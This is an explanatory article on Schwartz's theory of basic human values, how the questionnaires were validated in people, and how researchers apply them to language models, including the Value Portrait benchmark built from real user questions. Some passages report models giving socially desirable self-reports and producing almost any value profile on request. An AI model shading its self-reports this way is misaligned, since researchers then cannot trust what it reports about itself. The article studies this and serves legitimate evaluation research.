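# Measuring the values of large language models with Schwartz's value theory and real user questions

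## What are Schwartz's basic values, and how are they measured in people?

Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which comes from cross-cultural psychology, describes the broad goals that people in all societies recognise but rank differently. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published it in 1992, and researchers have since used it in surveys in dozens of countries. More recently they have applied it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model's answers to questions about careers, families and politics will support some aims more than others, and researchers can use Schwartz's ten values to describe which. Some researchers give models the questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people, while Value Portrait, a benchmark from 2025, starts from questions that people really ask. Both approaches take their categories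 and much of their statistics from research on human beings.

### Ten goals that people rank differently

In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Honesty is a value in this sense because it can matter at work, in sport and among strangers. Schwartz wrote the proposal for the European Social Survey, a recurring poll of national populations. In it, he criticizes the value questions then in common use because many of them measured attitudes, which concern a particular object or moment. In a popular scale by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, for example, people chose among goals for their country, one of which was fighting rising prices. When Clarke and colleagues replaced that goal with creating more jobs, the number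 of people who counted as "materialists" changed substantially, and which wording produced more of them depended on whether unemployment or inflation was high. Values as Schwartz defines them should not shift so easily with wording or economic conditions.

How a person ranks the values matters as much as the range the values cover. Most people approve of both kindness and success but differ in which they put first when the two conflict. Schwartz gives the example of going to church, which may express Tradition, Conformity, Security and Benevolence while working against Hedonism, Self-Direction and Stimulation. On his account, the balance among all of these values guides the choice, rather than any single one.

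Schwartz derived the ten values from three requirements he considers universal: the biological needs of individuals, coordination between people, and the survival of groups. Conformity, for example, comes from the last two, because conversations and communities both suffer if everyone acts on every impulse.

| Basic value | Central goal | Higher-order value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universalism | Understanding, tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-Transcendence |
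| Benevolence | The welfare of the people one is often in contact with | Self-Transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social norms | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, of relationships and of oneself | Conservation |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-Enhancement |
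| Achievement | Personal success through competence, by society's standards | Self-Enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to Change (partly Self-Enhancement) |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to Change |
| Self-Direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to Change |

Some of these values are easy to confuse. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz distinguishes Benevolence, which is concern for the welfare of one's own circle, from Universalism, which is concern for everyone's welfare. Conformity means deference to people one deals with directly, such as parents or bosses, whose expectations may change, while Tradition means deference to customs and doctrines from the past.

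### The circle

The table lists the ten values in roughly the order Schwartz places them around a circle, with Self-Direction next to Universalism where the circle closes. Neighbouring values share a motivation. Power and Achievement are neighbours because a person who seeks success can usually seek status with the same actions. Values on opposite sides conflict. Achievement is opposite Benevolence because someone intent on getting ahead will often have to ignore people who need help.

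The four higher-order values in the right-hand column are arcs of this circle and form two opposed pairs. Self-Transcendence (concern for others) is opposite Self-Enhancement (concern for one's own interests and rank), and Openness to Change is opposite Conservation (order, self-restraint and preserving tradition). Hedonism lies on the border between two arcs, but Schwartz suggests counting it under Openness to Change because it was closer to that value in about three quarters of the more than 200 samples he had studied.

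The theory allows for more or fewer than ten values. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, describes the circle as a continuum in which each value shades into the next, so researchers can divide it into as many or as few values as suits them. Schwartz, Cieciuch, Vecchione and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, divided it into 19. They split Self-Direction into freedom of thought and freedom of action, and Universalism into tolerance, concern for justice and care for nature. They also added humility and face (the protection of one's public image), which lie on the borders between higher-order groups. They found that people in 15 samples from 10 countries, 6,059 respondents in total, distinguished the 19 values. Researchers who need less detail still use the ten.

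### From portraits to scores

The older of the two main instruments is the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS). Respondents rate 56 or 57 abstract terms, such as equality or pleasure, as guiding principles in their own lives. Each term comes with a short explanation. The scale runs from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). Most of its points are positive because people in pretests rated most values as mildly to very important and needed more positive options to distinguish between them.

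Rating abstract nouns is an odd task, and people with little schooling found it hard. Schwartz therefore developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), in which respondents read short descriptions of other people. One item for Power describes a man who cares about being rich and wants plenty of money and expensive possessions. Respondents rate how similar he is to them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Women read about a woman instead. The questionnaire need not use the word "value". Schwartz and his colleagues simplified the wording until eleven-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item.

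Schwartz deliberately has respondents compare the portrait with themselves, rather than themselves with the portrait. He reasons that a person who starts from "me" will think of many traits that the portrait lacks, and may miss the one similarity that matters.

The PVQ exists in versions with 21, 40 and 57 items. The European Social Survey uses the 21-item version, which has two portraits for each value except Universalism, which has three. A respondent's score on a value is the mean of their ratings of its portraits. GESIS, a German social-science institute, documents a coding for this version in which "very much like me" is 1 and "not like me at all" is 6, so a low number means that the value is important to the respondent. GESIS recommends inverting the ratings before computing anything.

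### Centring

Even after inversion the raw scores are hard to compare, because people use rating scales differently. Some find nearly every portrait somewhat like them and others hardly any. The usual remedies take out the person's general level of agreement. One of them is centring, which subtracts the person's average over all items from each value score:

centred score = average on the value's items − average on all items

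Take someone whose ratings average 4.0 over the whole questionnaire, with 5.0 on Benevolence and 2.5 on Power. The centred scores are +1.0 for Benevolence and −1.5 for Power. The second figure does not mean that this person is against Power, only that portraits of powerful people resemble them less than the average portrait does. (Researchers who want to relate values to something else, such as voting, more often keep the raw scores and hold the person's average constant statistically. Schwartz prefers this where it is possible, and the purpose is the same.)

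Centring is justified if, as the theory holds, trade-offs between values guide behaviour, because relative priority is then the quantity to measure. But centring discards the absolute strength of every value. A second person who averages 3.0, with 4.0 on Benevolence and 1.5 on Power, gets the same centred scores as the first, although they rated every portrait as less like themselves. A respondent who ticks "very much like me" for every portrait scores zero on all ten values, as does one who always ticks "not like me at all".

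Centring also creates a little of the opposition between values. Each person's centred ratings sum to zero over the questionnaire, so a rise in one value forces a fall somewhere else. If all ten values had the same number of items and the same spread, the average correlation between two of them would have to be −1/9, or about −0.11, whatever people were like.

### Correlation, reliability and validity

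A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that describes how closely two measurements go together across people. At +1 the two measurements follow a rising straight line exactly, at −1 they follow a falling one exactly, and at 0 they have no straight-line relationship. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measurement that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.30 corresponds to 9%.

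Reliability is the consistency of a test's results, both across items and over time. If the items are consistent, people who see themselves in one Benevolence portrait tend to see themselves in the others. Psychologists measure consistency across items with a coefficient called alpha, which approaches 1 as the agreement becomes perfect, and many look for at least 0.70. Validity is whether the test measures what it is meant to measure. A Benevolence scale that actually measured the wish to look kind could give the same result every week, and so be reliable without being valid.

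Schwartz compares his four instruments on several criteria. The PVQ-RR in the table is the 57-item version of the PVQ.

| Instrument | Items | Form of an item | Average alpha, ten values | Samples that separated all ten values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVS | 57 | Abstract term with gloss | 0.61 | 30% |
| PVQ-21 | 21 | Portrait, two sentences | 0.57 | 79% |
| PVQ-40 | 40 | Portrait, two sentences | 0.64 | 44% |
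| PVQ-RR | 57 | Portrait, one sentence | 0.77 | 80% |

Three of the four alphas are low by ordinary standards. Schwartz answers that he chose items to cover the breadth of each value rather than repeat one idea, so one portrait for Power is about wealth and another is about giving orders. With only two items per value, alpha could not be expected to be high. This is a fair but partial answer, and Schwartz admits that he does not know how reliable a two-item score should be. Stability over time looks better. When students in Israel and Germany filled in the PVQ twice, two and six weeks apart, the correlations between their scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.88.

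Israeli students completed both the SVS and the PVQ as a check on validity. Correlations between the two measures of the same value ranged from 0.44 for Conformity to 0.70 for Stimulation, and were always higher than the correlations with the other nine values. The group's average ranking of the ten values was almost identical under the two methods (a correlation of 0.95), so the scores do not depend on one style of question. However, both instruments are self-reports designed by the same author, and their agreement does not show whether people act on the values they report.

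### The same circle in many countries

Researchers mostly test the circle with multidimensional scaling, which plots each item as a point and puts items close together when people rate them similarly. If the theory is right, the items for each value should fill their own region, and the regions should follow the predicted order around the circle. Schwartz reports support for this from 210 samples in 67 countries, with 64,271 respondents. Ten values can be arranged around a circle in 181,440 different orders, so a close match is unlikely to be due to chance.

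The last column of the table above shows weaker support for the theory. Fewer than a third of the SVS samples yielded ten separate regions. Schwartz's more lenient criterion requires at least eight separate values plus one pair of neighbours that run together, and 76% of SVS samples met it, as did 88% to 96% of samples for the three versions of the PVQ. (The 21-item version probably did better than the 40-item one because of sample size rather than its items. The European Social Survey, which used the 21-item version, had more than 1,000 people in every sample, while most of the other samples had 150 to 300.) The large oppositions in the theory therefore seem well supported, but the borders between neighbouring values much less so. A gap between Self-Transcendence and Self-Enhancement is more reliable than one between Power and Achievement.

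Schwartz concedes that it is harder to test whether the ten values cover all basic values. Researchers in 18 countries added items that they thought his survey had missed. These items correlated with the existing values as he expected, and none of them suggested an eleventh value.

### The order that most societies share

The average order of values is surprisingly uniform across nations, given how much people disagree about values. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, collected SVS ratings from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations, from schoolteachers in 56 and from college students in 54. The means below are on the SVS scale, adjusted to centre each sample around 4.00.

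| Basic value | General population | Teachers | Students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benevolence | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Self-Direction | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
| Universalism | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.25 |
| Security | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | 4.17 | 3.98 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Hedonism | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.82 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.43 |
| Tradition | 2.85 | 3.02 | 2.73 |
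| Power | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 |

Schwartz and Bardi then correlated each nation's ten means with the average of the other nations. The correlation was typically about 0.9 in all three sets of samples. The clearest exceptions were the Black African samples and students in Fiji and the Philippines, who put Conformity first and gave unusually little weight to Self-Direction. For Ugandan students, the correlation was only 0.57. Measurement error may explain some of these differences, since respondents in six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, did not separate several of the values. But the exceptions all differed in the same direction, and Schwartz and Bardi treat them as a real alternative order of values.

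They tentatively explain the common order by what groups need to function. Groups need cooperation among close members above all, so parents and teachers instil Benevolence early and often. Groups also need people who will work and solve problems. They can tolerate only limited self-interest, so Power ranks last.

Value rankings are most informative when compared with a baseline. American students, like students nearly everywhere, rank Benevolence first. They differ from the worldwide student average in ranking Hedonism third rather than seventh, and Universalism seventh rather than third. Similarly, a survey of almost any human population would put Benevolence roughly at the top and Power roughly at the bottom, so a language model's profile is informative to the extent that it departs from this pattern.

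### Do values predict what people do?

People's values predict their behaviour to some extent. In a laboratory game that Schwartz describes, 90 students divided money between themselves and an unnamed partner, and could cooperate by giving up a little of their own share so that the partner received the most. Cooperation correlated most strongly with Benevolence, at 0.38. Going round the circle from Benevolence by way of Universalism, the correlations were 0.32, 0.06, −0.08, −0.18, −0.19 and, at Power, −0.37. Going the other way, they were 0.12 for Tradition, 0.01 for Conformity and −0.08 for Security. The circle implies this steady decline in both directions for any behaviour that one value strongly favours, so the pattern is better evidence for the theory than any single correlation. The results also reflect the trade-off between Benevolence and Power. Among students high on Benevolence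 and low on Power, 87% cooperated, compared with 35% to 43% in the other three combinations.

These relations are usually weaker outside the laboratory. In the Italian election of 2001, voting for the centre-right correlated 0.20 with Security and −0.28 with Universalism among 2,849 adults from the Rome region. The correlation with Universalism accounts for about 8% of the variation in the vote. Age, income and education were weaker predictors, all correlating below 0.08, and the ten values together explained almost three times as much of the variation as the five standard personality traits. For alcohol use in South Africa, the strongest correlation Schwartz reports is −0.18, with Tradition.

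These studies are correlational, and in the two surveys people reported their own behaviour as well as their values. Schwartz points to experiments by Verplanken and Holland as evidence of causation. They found that making particular values more salient to participants affected their behaviour. A person's value profile helps predict how they tend to behave on average, but it is a poor guide to what they will do on a particular occasion.

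### What psychologists hold against the method

The oldest complaint about the questionnaires is that they record only what people say. Sagiv, Roccas and colleagues (2017), in *Personal values in human life*, accept that values are subjective and reflect what people think and state about themselves, and that researchers and laypeople sometimes doubt them for that reason. Schwartz responds with the behavioural evidence and a study in Finland and Israel, in which people with a stronger tendency to present themselves favourably did not rate values as more important. This only partly answers the complaint. Schwartz and Bardi explain the common order of values by what societies find desirable, so the answers that sound good are largely the ones most people give, and a respondent who merely knew what to say would look much like everyone else.

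Other objections concern the questionnaire items. Many portraits in the shorter versions combine two ideas, such as being successful and liking to impress people, and a respondent may identify with only one of them. Schwartz therefore switched to single sentences in the 57-item version. The portraits also omit any setting, because basic values are supposed to hold across settings. Schwartz grants that a person's priorities at work or in the family may differ somewhat from their general ones, but a questionnaire without situations cannot measure by how much. Most of the evidence here comes from Schwartz and his collaborators, who have had good reason to look for the circular structure.

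### What "a model's values" can mean

Psychologists treat a person's PVQ score as a sign of a lasting motive behind the answers. "The model's values" can mean something that doesn't assume such a motive, namely a stable pattern, over many questions, in which of the ten kinds of goal a language model's answers support more and which less. Researchers can report a value profile only if the order of the ten values stays the same when someone rewords a question or asks it again. The profile is then true of the model's output whether or not the model wants or feels anything, and whether or not ten categories from human psychology are the best ones for it.

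## What goes wrong when a model fills in a human values questionnaire?

The easiest way to get a language model's value profile is to paste the PVQ into a prompt and have the model rate the questionnaire's portraits of people on a six-point scale. Researchers have done this since 2022. They soon had scores for all ten values, but the scores depended heavily on how they asked.

### From GPT-3 to simulated populations

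Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022), in *Who is GPT-3?*, gave the 21-item PVQ to GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. They kept the portraits almost unchanged, replacing "he" and "she" with "they", and asked for a number after each one. Because a model's output varies between requests, by an amount that depends on a setting called temperature, they collected 100 answers per item at each of ten temperatures, plus a single answer at temperature zero.

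Miotto and colleagues first gave GPT-3 each portrait on its own, and it rated nearly all of them highly. They then repeated the exercise with the previous portraits and answers included in each prompt, because a person filling in a form can remember their earlier answers. In the means below, 6 is the greatest importance.

| Basic value | Each item alone | With earlier answers in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
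| Self-Direction | 5.84 | 5.42 |
| Universalism | 5.92 | 5.39 |
| Benevolence | 5.95 | 5.30 |
| Stimulation | 5.14 | 5.25 |
| Hedonism | 5.17 | 4.01 |
| Achievement | 5.62 | 3.85 |
| Power | 5.34 | 2.92 |
| Tradition | 5.12 | 2.74 |
| Security | 5.87 | 2.69 |
| Conformity | 4.51 | 2.17 |

Security falls from third place to ninth and Stimulation rises from eighth to fourth, although the model and the portraits are the same. The rank correlation between the two columns is only about 0.56. Miotto and colleagues regard the second column as more human because the three Conservation values now have similar scores and no longer appear alongside an equally high score for Stimulation.

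Their comparison with people is less reliable. The human averages they print rank Security last of the ten values, but Schwartz and Bardi found it fourth in general populations. The last five columns seem to be misaligned by one, since moving Security to the front of them puts Power last, as usual. If so, GPT-3's second score for Security was nearly two points below the human average, rather than just under one.

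In *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (2024), Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues gave the 57-item PVQ ten times each to Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in August 2023. They compared the results with those of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. All four chatbots scored above the human median on Universalism and below it on Achievement and Power. Most also scored higher on Self-Direction and lower on Security, but scores on Benevolence and Conformity varied between chatbots.

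Hadar-Shoval and colleagues concluded that the questionnaire measures "value-like" constructs in models reliably and validly, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. They calculated alpha and the correlations between values over 40 completed questionnaires from only four chatbots, so the figures probably mostly reflect differences between those four products. The correlations also only partly match Schwartz's circle. Tradition and Conformity correlated at 0.62, as neighbours should. But Power and Achievement, which are also neighbours, correlated at −0.07, and Achievement and Benevolence, which should conflict, correlated at +0.26.

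The circle is a pattern of correlations across people, so a single respondent cannot show it. In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) therefore treated each run of a model as a separate respondent. They gave the 57-item PVQ to GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models, with 300 runs for each of five prompts, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. One prompt contained only the questionnaire and its instructions. The others also told the model to answer as someone with a certain title and surname, someone of a certain age, gender, occupation and hobby, a character it had invented earlier, or a person who holds one particular value (a "value anchor"). They took the wording of the anchors from a different questionnaire so that no anchor repeated a PVQ item.

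They then plotted the values as psychologists do for people and measured how far each value lay from its position in the human data. A misfit of 0 would be a perfect match.

| Prompt | Misfit with the human circle, lowest to highest |
| --- | --- |
| Questionnaire only | 0.42–0.92 |
| Title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| Demographic details | 0.15–0.75 |
| Invented character | 0.22–0.58 |
| Value anchor | 0.10–0.23 |

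When models were given only the questionnaire, their runs either hardly differed from one another or were internally inconsistent, with different answers to items that measure the same value. Rozen and colleagues conclude that one cannot treat language models as individuals with a coherent set of priorities. The models more easily reproduced the average order in which humans rank the values. The rank correlation between the models' average order and the human order exceeded 0.8 for many combinations of model and prompt, but it was far lower for GPT-4 with only the questionnaire.

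The anchor works because a model told to answer as a person with one value also rates that value's neighbours high and its opposites low. Each prompt named only one value, so the models must have learned in training how values go together in people. But a model could know this about people without having stable priorities in its own answers.

### Items that models have already read

Miotto and colleagues suspected in 2022 that GPT-3's training data included the questionnaire, and perhaps also research describing a normal profile. The PVQ is easy to find in papers and online archives. A model trained on them could reproduce a typical respondent's answers, which would be weak evidence of how it handles other questions.

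Han, Song and colleagues (2025) were the first to measure this systematically, in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*. They tested 21 models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the 40-item PVQ and three questionnaires about personality and morals. The table gives the average results for the PVQ. F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1, and the errors are in points on the six-point scale.

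| Task for the model | Average result | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduce an item from its number | Similarity 0.37 | 0.41 (a definition of the value) |
| Supply a missing keyword | 57% correct | 41% (a low-scoring model) |
| Name the value that an item measures | F1 0.91 | 0.10 (guessing) |
| Give the score for each answer option | Error 0.28 | 1.94 (guessing) |
| Pick the answer that yields a requested score | Error 0.35 | 2.17 (guessing) |

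These results are only limited evidence of contamination. The average model's reconstruction of an item was no closer to the original than a textbook definition of the value would have been. A model can also name the value behind an item without having seen the item before, because the definitions make it clear that a portrait of a man who wants to be rich belongs to Power. Recovering a missing keyword is better evidence, and models did this more often for the PVQ than for the other three questionnaires (31% to 35%). But a model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence, and Han and colleagues had no newly written items for comparison.

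The models also varied widely around the average. Across all four questionnaires, GPT-5 scored 0.56 for similarity when reproducing items, against a baseline of 0.32, and filled in 79% of the missing keywords. GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.21 and filled in 27%. The strongest models therefore seem to have learned the items. Since larger models within a family generally did better, models released since 2025 have probably learned them at least as well.

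The last row of the table matters most for value profiles. The models could usually hit a score when told to aim for it, so a good model can produce almost any profile on request. Han and colleagues did not test whether models steer their scores without being asked, leaving that to later work.

One remedy is to reword the items or write new ones. Miotto and colleagues proposed this but noted that nobody has validated the new wording on people. Rewording helps against recall of exact phrases, but it cannot do much about a model's ability to recognise what an item measures, which was already close to perfect. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) wrote new items and checked them against people's PVQ scores, which addresses the lack of validation. They also published the items, as makers of benchmarks generally do, so later models may have trained on those too.

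### Portraits of human lives

*Value Portrait* also objects that questionnaires for people often contain abstract statements, such as "I am talkative", which may not apply to a language model. Many PVQ portraits also assume a human life. One Benevolence item describes someone who finds it important to take care of the people close to them, but a chatbot has no obvious counterpart to family and friends. It also has no bodily pleasures, which matter for Hedonism, and nothing to spend the money on in the Power portrait.

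A model will answer a question about itself even when the question doesn't apply to it. Miotto and colleagues gave GPT-3 a values questionnaire and also asked for its age and gender. The ages it gave averaged 27.5 years and ranged from 13 to 75, with younger ages at higher temperatures. It gave its gender as female about two thirds of the time. GPT-3 produced its rating of a portrait of someone who wants expensive things in the same way, so that rating is no more informative than its stated age or gender, even though it is a number on a scale from 1 to 6.

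Hadar-Shoval and colleagues avoided the problem by asking each chatbot how well a statement matched the personality its creators wanted it to have. That question at least has a true answer, but it is about a company's intentions, and a model could answer it using information about the company in its training data.

Researchers can also give the model a human life, as Rozen and colleagues did with their simulated respondents, so that the portraits make sense. With hundreds of varied respondents, they can run the usual checks on correlations and reliability. This works well for imitating human samples, which was Rozen and colleagues' main purpose. But it is a poor way to find out what a model's answers favour when nobody has assigned it a character, because the average over 300 simulated people depends on which people the researchers chose to simulate.

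Researchers can also replace the portraits with concrete situations of the kind that users bring to chatbots, as Han and colleagues do in *Value Portrait*. A model doesn't need to have a sister to take a position on how to answer someone who has fallen out with theirs. But the rating question still suits a human respondent, because it asks the model how similar a response is to its "own thoughts".

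### Wording, order and labels

The answer scales in these early studies ran in different directions. In Miotto and colleagues' prompt, 1 meant "very much like me", while for Hadar-Shoval and Rozen, 6 did. The direction matters if a model's answers depend on anything other than what the options mean, such as their order. When GPT-3 answered each item alone, it nearly always chose 1 for the Benevolence and Universalism portraits, and 1 was also the first option on the list. It may have been agreeing with the portraits or just picking the first option, and we can't tell which from the data without a reversed scale.

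There is good reason to suspect the second. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on such biases, most of it from older models. In one experiment it describes, Zheng and colleagues gave models a balanced set of 1,000 multiple-choice questions. LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 preferred C. The letters caused most of the imbalance, rather than the positions. It largely persisted when Zheng and colleagues moved the letters to other positions and shrank considerably when they removed them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a preference for the letter A across 43 models. After they corrected for order and labels, the models' answers to survey questions were close to random.

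Order effects still occur. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models choose between pairs of responses to the same situation, and showed every pair in both orders. They tested 35 configurations, each a model with fixed settings. The order significantly affected the choice in all 18 configurations that gave enough usable answers. Ten favoured the first option and eight the second, by up to 16 percentage points from an even split. The typical shift was much smaller, but two values often have similar scores in a profile, so even a small shift can change which one ranks higher.

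Researchers disagree about how unstable the answers are overall. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions? (2024)* reports that large models were at least as consistent as 165 human participants, particularly on uncontroversial questions. *Do LLMs Have Values? (2026)* reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 changed their answers between identical requests on a subjective task but not on mathematical problems. The subjective task, predicting which emoji belongs to a tweet, is only loosely connected with values, so the 2024 result is more relevant to questionnaires.

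The standard remedy is to ask in several ways and average the answers. For *Value Portrait*, Han and colleagues used three wordings of the instructions, each with the options in normal and reversed order, and took the mean of the six ratings. Averaging over both orders cancels a simple preference for one position. A model that always chose the first option would score 6 in one order and 1 in the other, which averages to 3.5 on every item. Centring would turn those scores into a flat profile, which is much better than a false one. However, a model with real leanings and a strong position bias will also look flatter than it should, and a reader who sees only the average cannot tell it from a model with mild preferences. Averaging over wordings also covers only the wordings that the researchers tried.

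Asking the same question many times helps much less. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from one to twenty repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. Wang and colleagues report that swapping the order of the options gave slightly better results than more repeats for the same amount of compute. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem either, because it hides how divided a model's answers are. A model that would otherwise answer 5 in 60% of runs and 2 in the other 40% will then answer 5 nearly every time.

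Didenko and colleagues also gave twenty models their own test, which places them on two cultural dimensions from Inglehart's work rather than on Schwartz's values. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale when the researchers changed such things as the topic or the role assigned to the model, but the order of the models stayed much the same. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to know which of two models leans further in some direction. But a value profile depends on the order of ten values within one model, and the *GYROval* results do not show that this order would hold under the same changes.

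### Answers that sound good

Models, like people, tend to present themselves favourably when they fill in questionnaires. *Large Language Model Psychometrics (2025)*, a systematic review, lists this among the distortions in models' self-reports, along with habits such as agreeing with everything. Models probably present themselves favourably because developers train them on human judgements of which answers are better, and people seldom prefer an answer that sounds selfish or domineering.

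Centring the scores removes a model's tendency to agree with every item, but not its tendency to give socially desirable answers, which raises Benevolence and lowers Power. Most societies rank the values in roughly the same order as socially desirable answers would, so the high rank correlations that Rozen and colleagues found between models and people are weak evidence of human-like priorities.

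This bias may not be an error in a model, however. A person's socially desirable answer is misleading because it may hide what they would really do. But if "the model's values" just means the pattern in its answers, and the model sounds equally considerate when a user asks for advice, then the questionnaire has measured those values correctly. The bias is a problem only to the extent that it is stronger in questionnaires than in ordinary use. Whether questionnaire scores match what models write is a separate empirical question.

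Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested the most promising remedy, although on the five standard personality traits rather than on values. They built a questionnaire of 30 pairs of statements, in which the respondent indicates which statement fits better and by how much. The statements in each pair belong to different traits but sound about equally good, so the respondent can't look better by choosing one over the other. They had nine models answer as invented characters with known personalities, so that they could compare the scores with the correct ones. All nine models showed large desirability effects on ordinary rating scales. The matched pairs reduced these effects substantially while mostly preserving the characters' intended profiles.

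This shows that the format can recover a profile that researchers have put into the prompt, but not yet that a model without a character has a profile to recover. Pairs for the ten values would also be harder to write, because a person who wants to control others would have to sound as attractive as one who looks after friends. Researchers would again have to present each pair in both orders.

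## How is a test built from questions people really ask?

Han and colleagues built *Value Portrait* from real questions, such as how to cope with loneliness or a difficult stepson. They wanted the test to have ecological validity, which means that it resembles the situations researchers want to draw conclusions about. The PVQ has little ecological validity when a language model fills it in.

Each item in *Value Portrait* pairs a question asked by a real person with one possible answer, written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. A survey of people then established which values each answer is associated with. The model being tested rates the answer.

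### Four sources of questions

Two of the sources are logs of conversations with chatbots. ShareGPT contains conversations that users had with GPT models and chose to share, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with many models, collected on the website Chatbot Arena. Han and colleagues took only the user's first message from each conversation.

The other two sources, Scruples and Dear Abby, contain questions that people asked other people. Scruples is a dataset of posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Dear Abby is an American newspaper column that answers readers' letters. Han and colleagues used the posts and letters but not the replies.

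The test uses real questions because earlier value tests for models relied on either safety scenarios or standard questionnaires, neither of which covers the range of situations in which people use chatbots. It also draws on Reddit and Dear Abby to capture more value-laden situations than people typically bring to a chatbot.

In the published examples, the Reddit posts and Dear Abby letters present conflicts between values more concretely than the questions from LMSYS and ShareGPT. One LMSYS question reads, in full, "What can I do, if I feel lonely." One from ShareGPT is "What is love?", which describes no situation and leaves nearly all the content to the answer. The Reddit posts are much longer. In one of about 200 words, a stepfather makes a seven-year-old finish a level of a video game because, as he tells the boy, "I'm tired of watching you quit". His demand sets perseverance against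 the child's enjoyment. A letter to Dear Abby comes from a mother of two small children whose husband spends the year hunting, fishing, bowling and playing ball games.

All four collections were public before the benchmark existed, so many models had probably seen some of the questions in training, perhaps along with the Reddit verdicts or Abby's advice. This matters less than it does for the PVQ, because a model rates the tested models' answers, which were new when Han and colleagues ran their tests in early 2025.

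### From 1.1 million questions to 104

Han and colleagues first decided how many questions they could get people to rate, then set their filters to leave that number. The table shows how many questions remained after each step.

| Step | Reddit | Dear Abby | ShareGPT | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting collection | 27,766 | 20,034 | 59,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Fixed rules | 287 | 17,609 | 19,000 | 234,000 |
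| Relevance to values | 188 | 15,171 | 3,000 | 24,000 |
| Diversity of values | 150 | 150 | 290 | 277 |
| Manual review | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives ShareGPT's starting count as 53,000.)

The fixed rules removed texts of unsuitable length and, from the chat logs, anything not in English. Reddit posts also needed at least 30 reactions from other users and an agreement ratio below 70%, which left only cases that divided readers. These rules eliminated 99% of the Reddit posts.

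GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, then removed harmful content, factual questions, questions about what a chatbot can do and anything else irrelevant to values. About 86% of the Dear Abby letters and 66% of the remaining Reddit posts passed, compared with 16% of the ShareGPT questions and 10% of the LMSYS questions. These rates give a rough idea of how often each kind of question involves values. GPT-4o-mini evidently did not classify most opening messages to a chatbot as questions that people with different values would want answered differently.

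Next, GPT-4o-mini estimated how many values each question could engage. Han and colleagues kept the 150 most diverse questions from Reddit and from Dear Abby. They required at least seven relevant values for ShareGPT questions and at least ten for LMSYS questions. If GPT-4o-mini used Schwartz's list of ten values, an LMSYS question had to engage all of them. The thresholds differ only because the LMSYS pool was eight times larger and they wanted a similar number of questions from both.

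Using GPT-4o-mini to select questions is somewhat inconsistent with the researchers' own argument, because they criticize other benchmarks for relying on the values that a human or machine annotator perceives in a text. The problem is limited, since GPT-4o-mini's judgements play no part in scoring. Still, the benchmark will lack questions whose connection with values GPT-4o-mini didn't notice.

Finally, Han and colleagues reviewed the remaining 867 questions by hand and kept 104. They say they applied the earlier criteria again to catch what the automatic filters had missed. But the 867 had already passed those criteria, and the reviewers rejected seven out of eight, so personal judgement must have played a large part. Another team following the same description would probably keep a different set.

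The equal quotas are also a choice. A sample proportional to the collections' sizes would have come almost entirely from LMSYS. With 26 from each source, a Dear Abby letter was about 50 times as likely to be selected as an LMSYS conversation.

### Five answers to each question

GPT-4o wrote five answers to each of the 104 questions, which makes 520 items. Han and colleagues instructed it to write answers of 25 to 50 words, each from a different perspective, that were realistic and relatable "yet polarizing", to vary the answers' appeal, and to consider controversial angles. They settled on this method after they tried to have GPT-4o write answers for a chosen value and mostly failed.

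One answer to the lonely user is to get back in touch with family, old friends or colleagues, because reviving old relationships can be more fulfilling than looking for new ones. An answer to the stepfather is to let the boy experience the natural consequences of quitting. For the person who spends money on impulse when bored, GPT-4o suggested urban exploration or geocaching, which are exciting and free. Three of the eight published examples have only 19 to 21 words, fewer than GPT-4o was asked to write.

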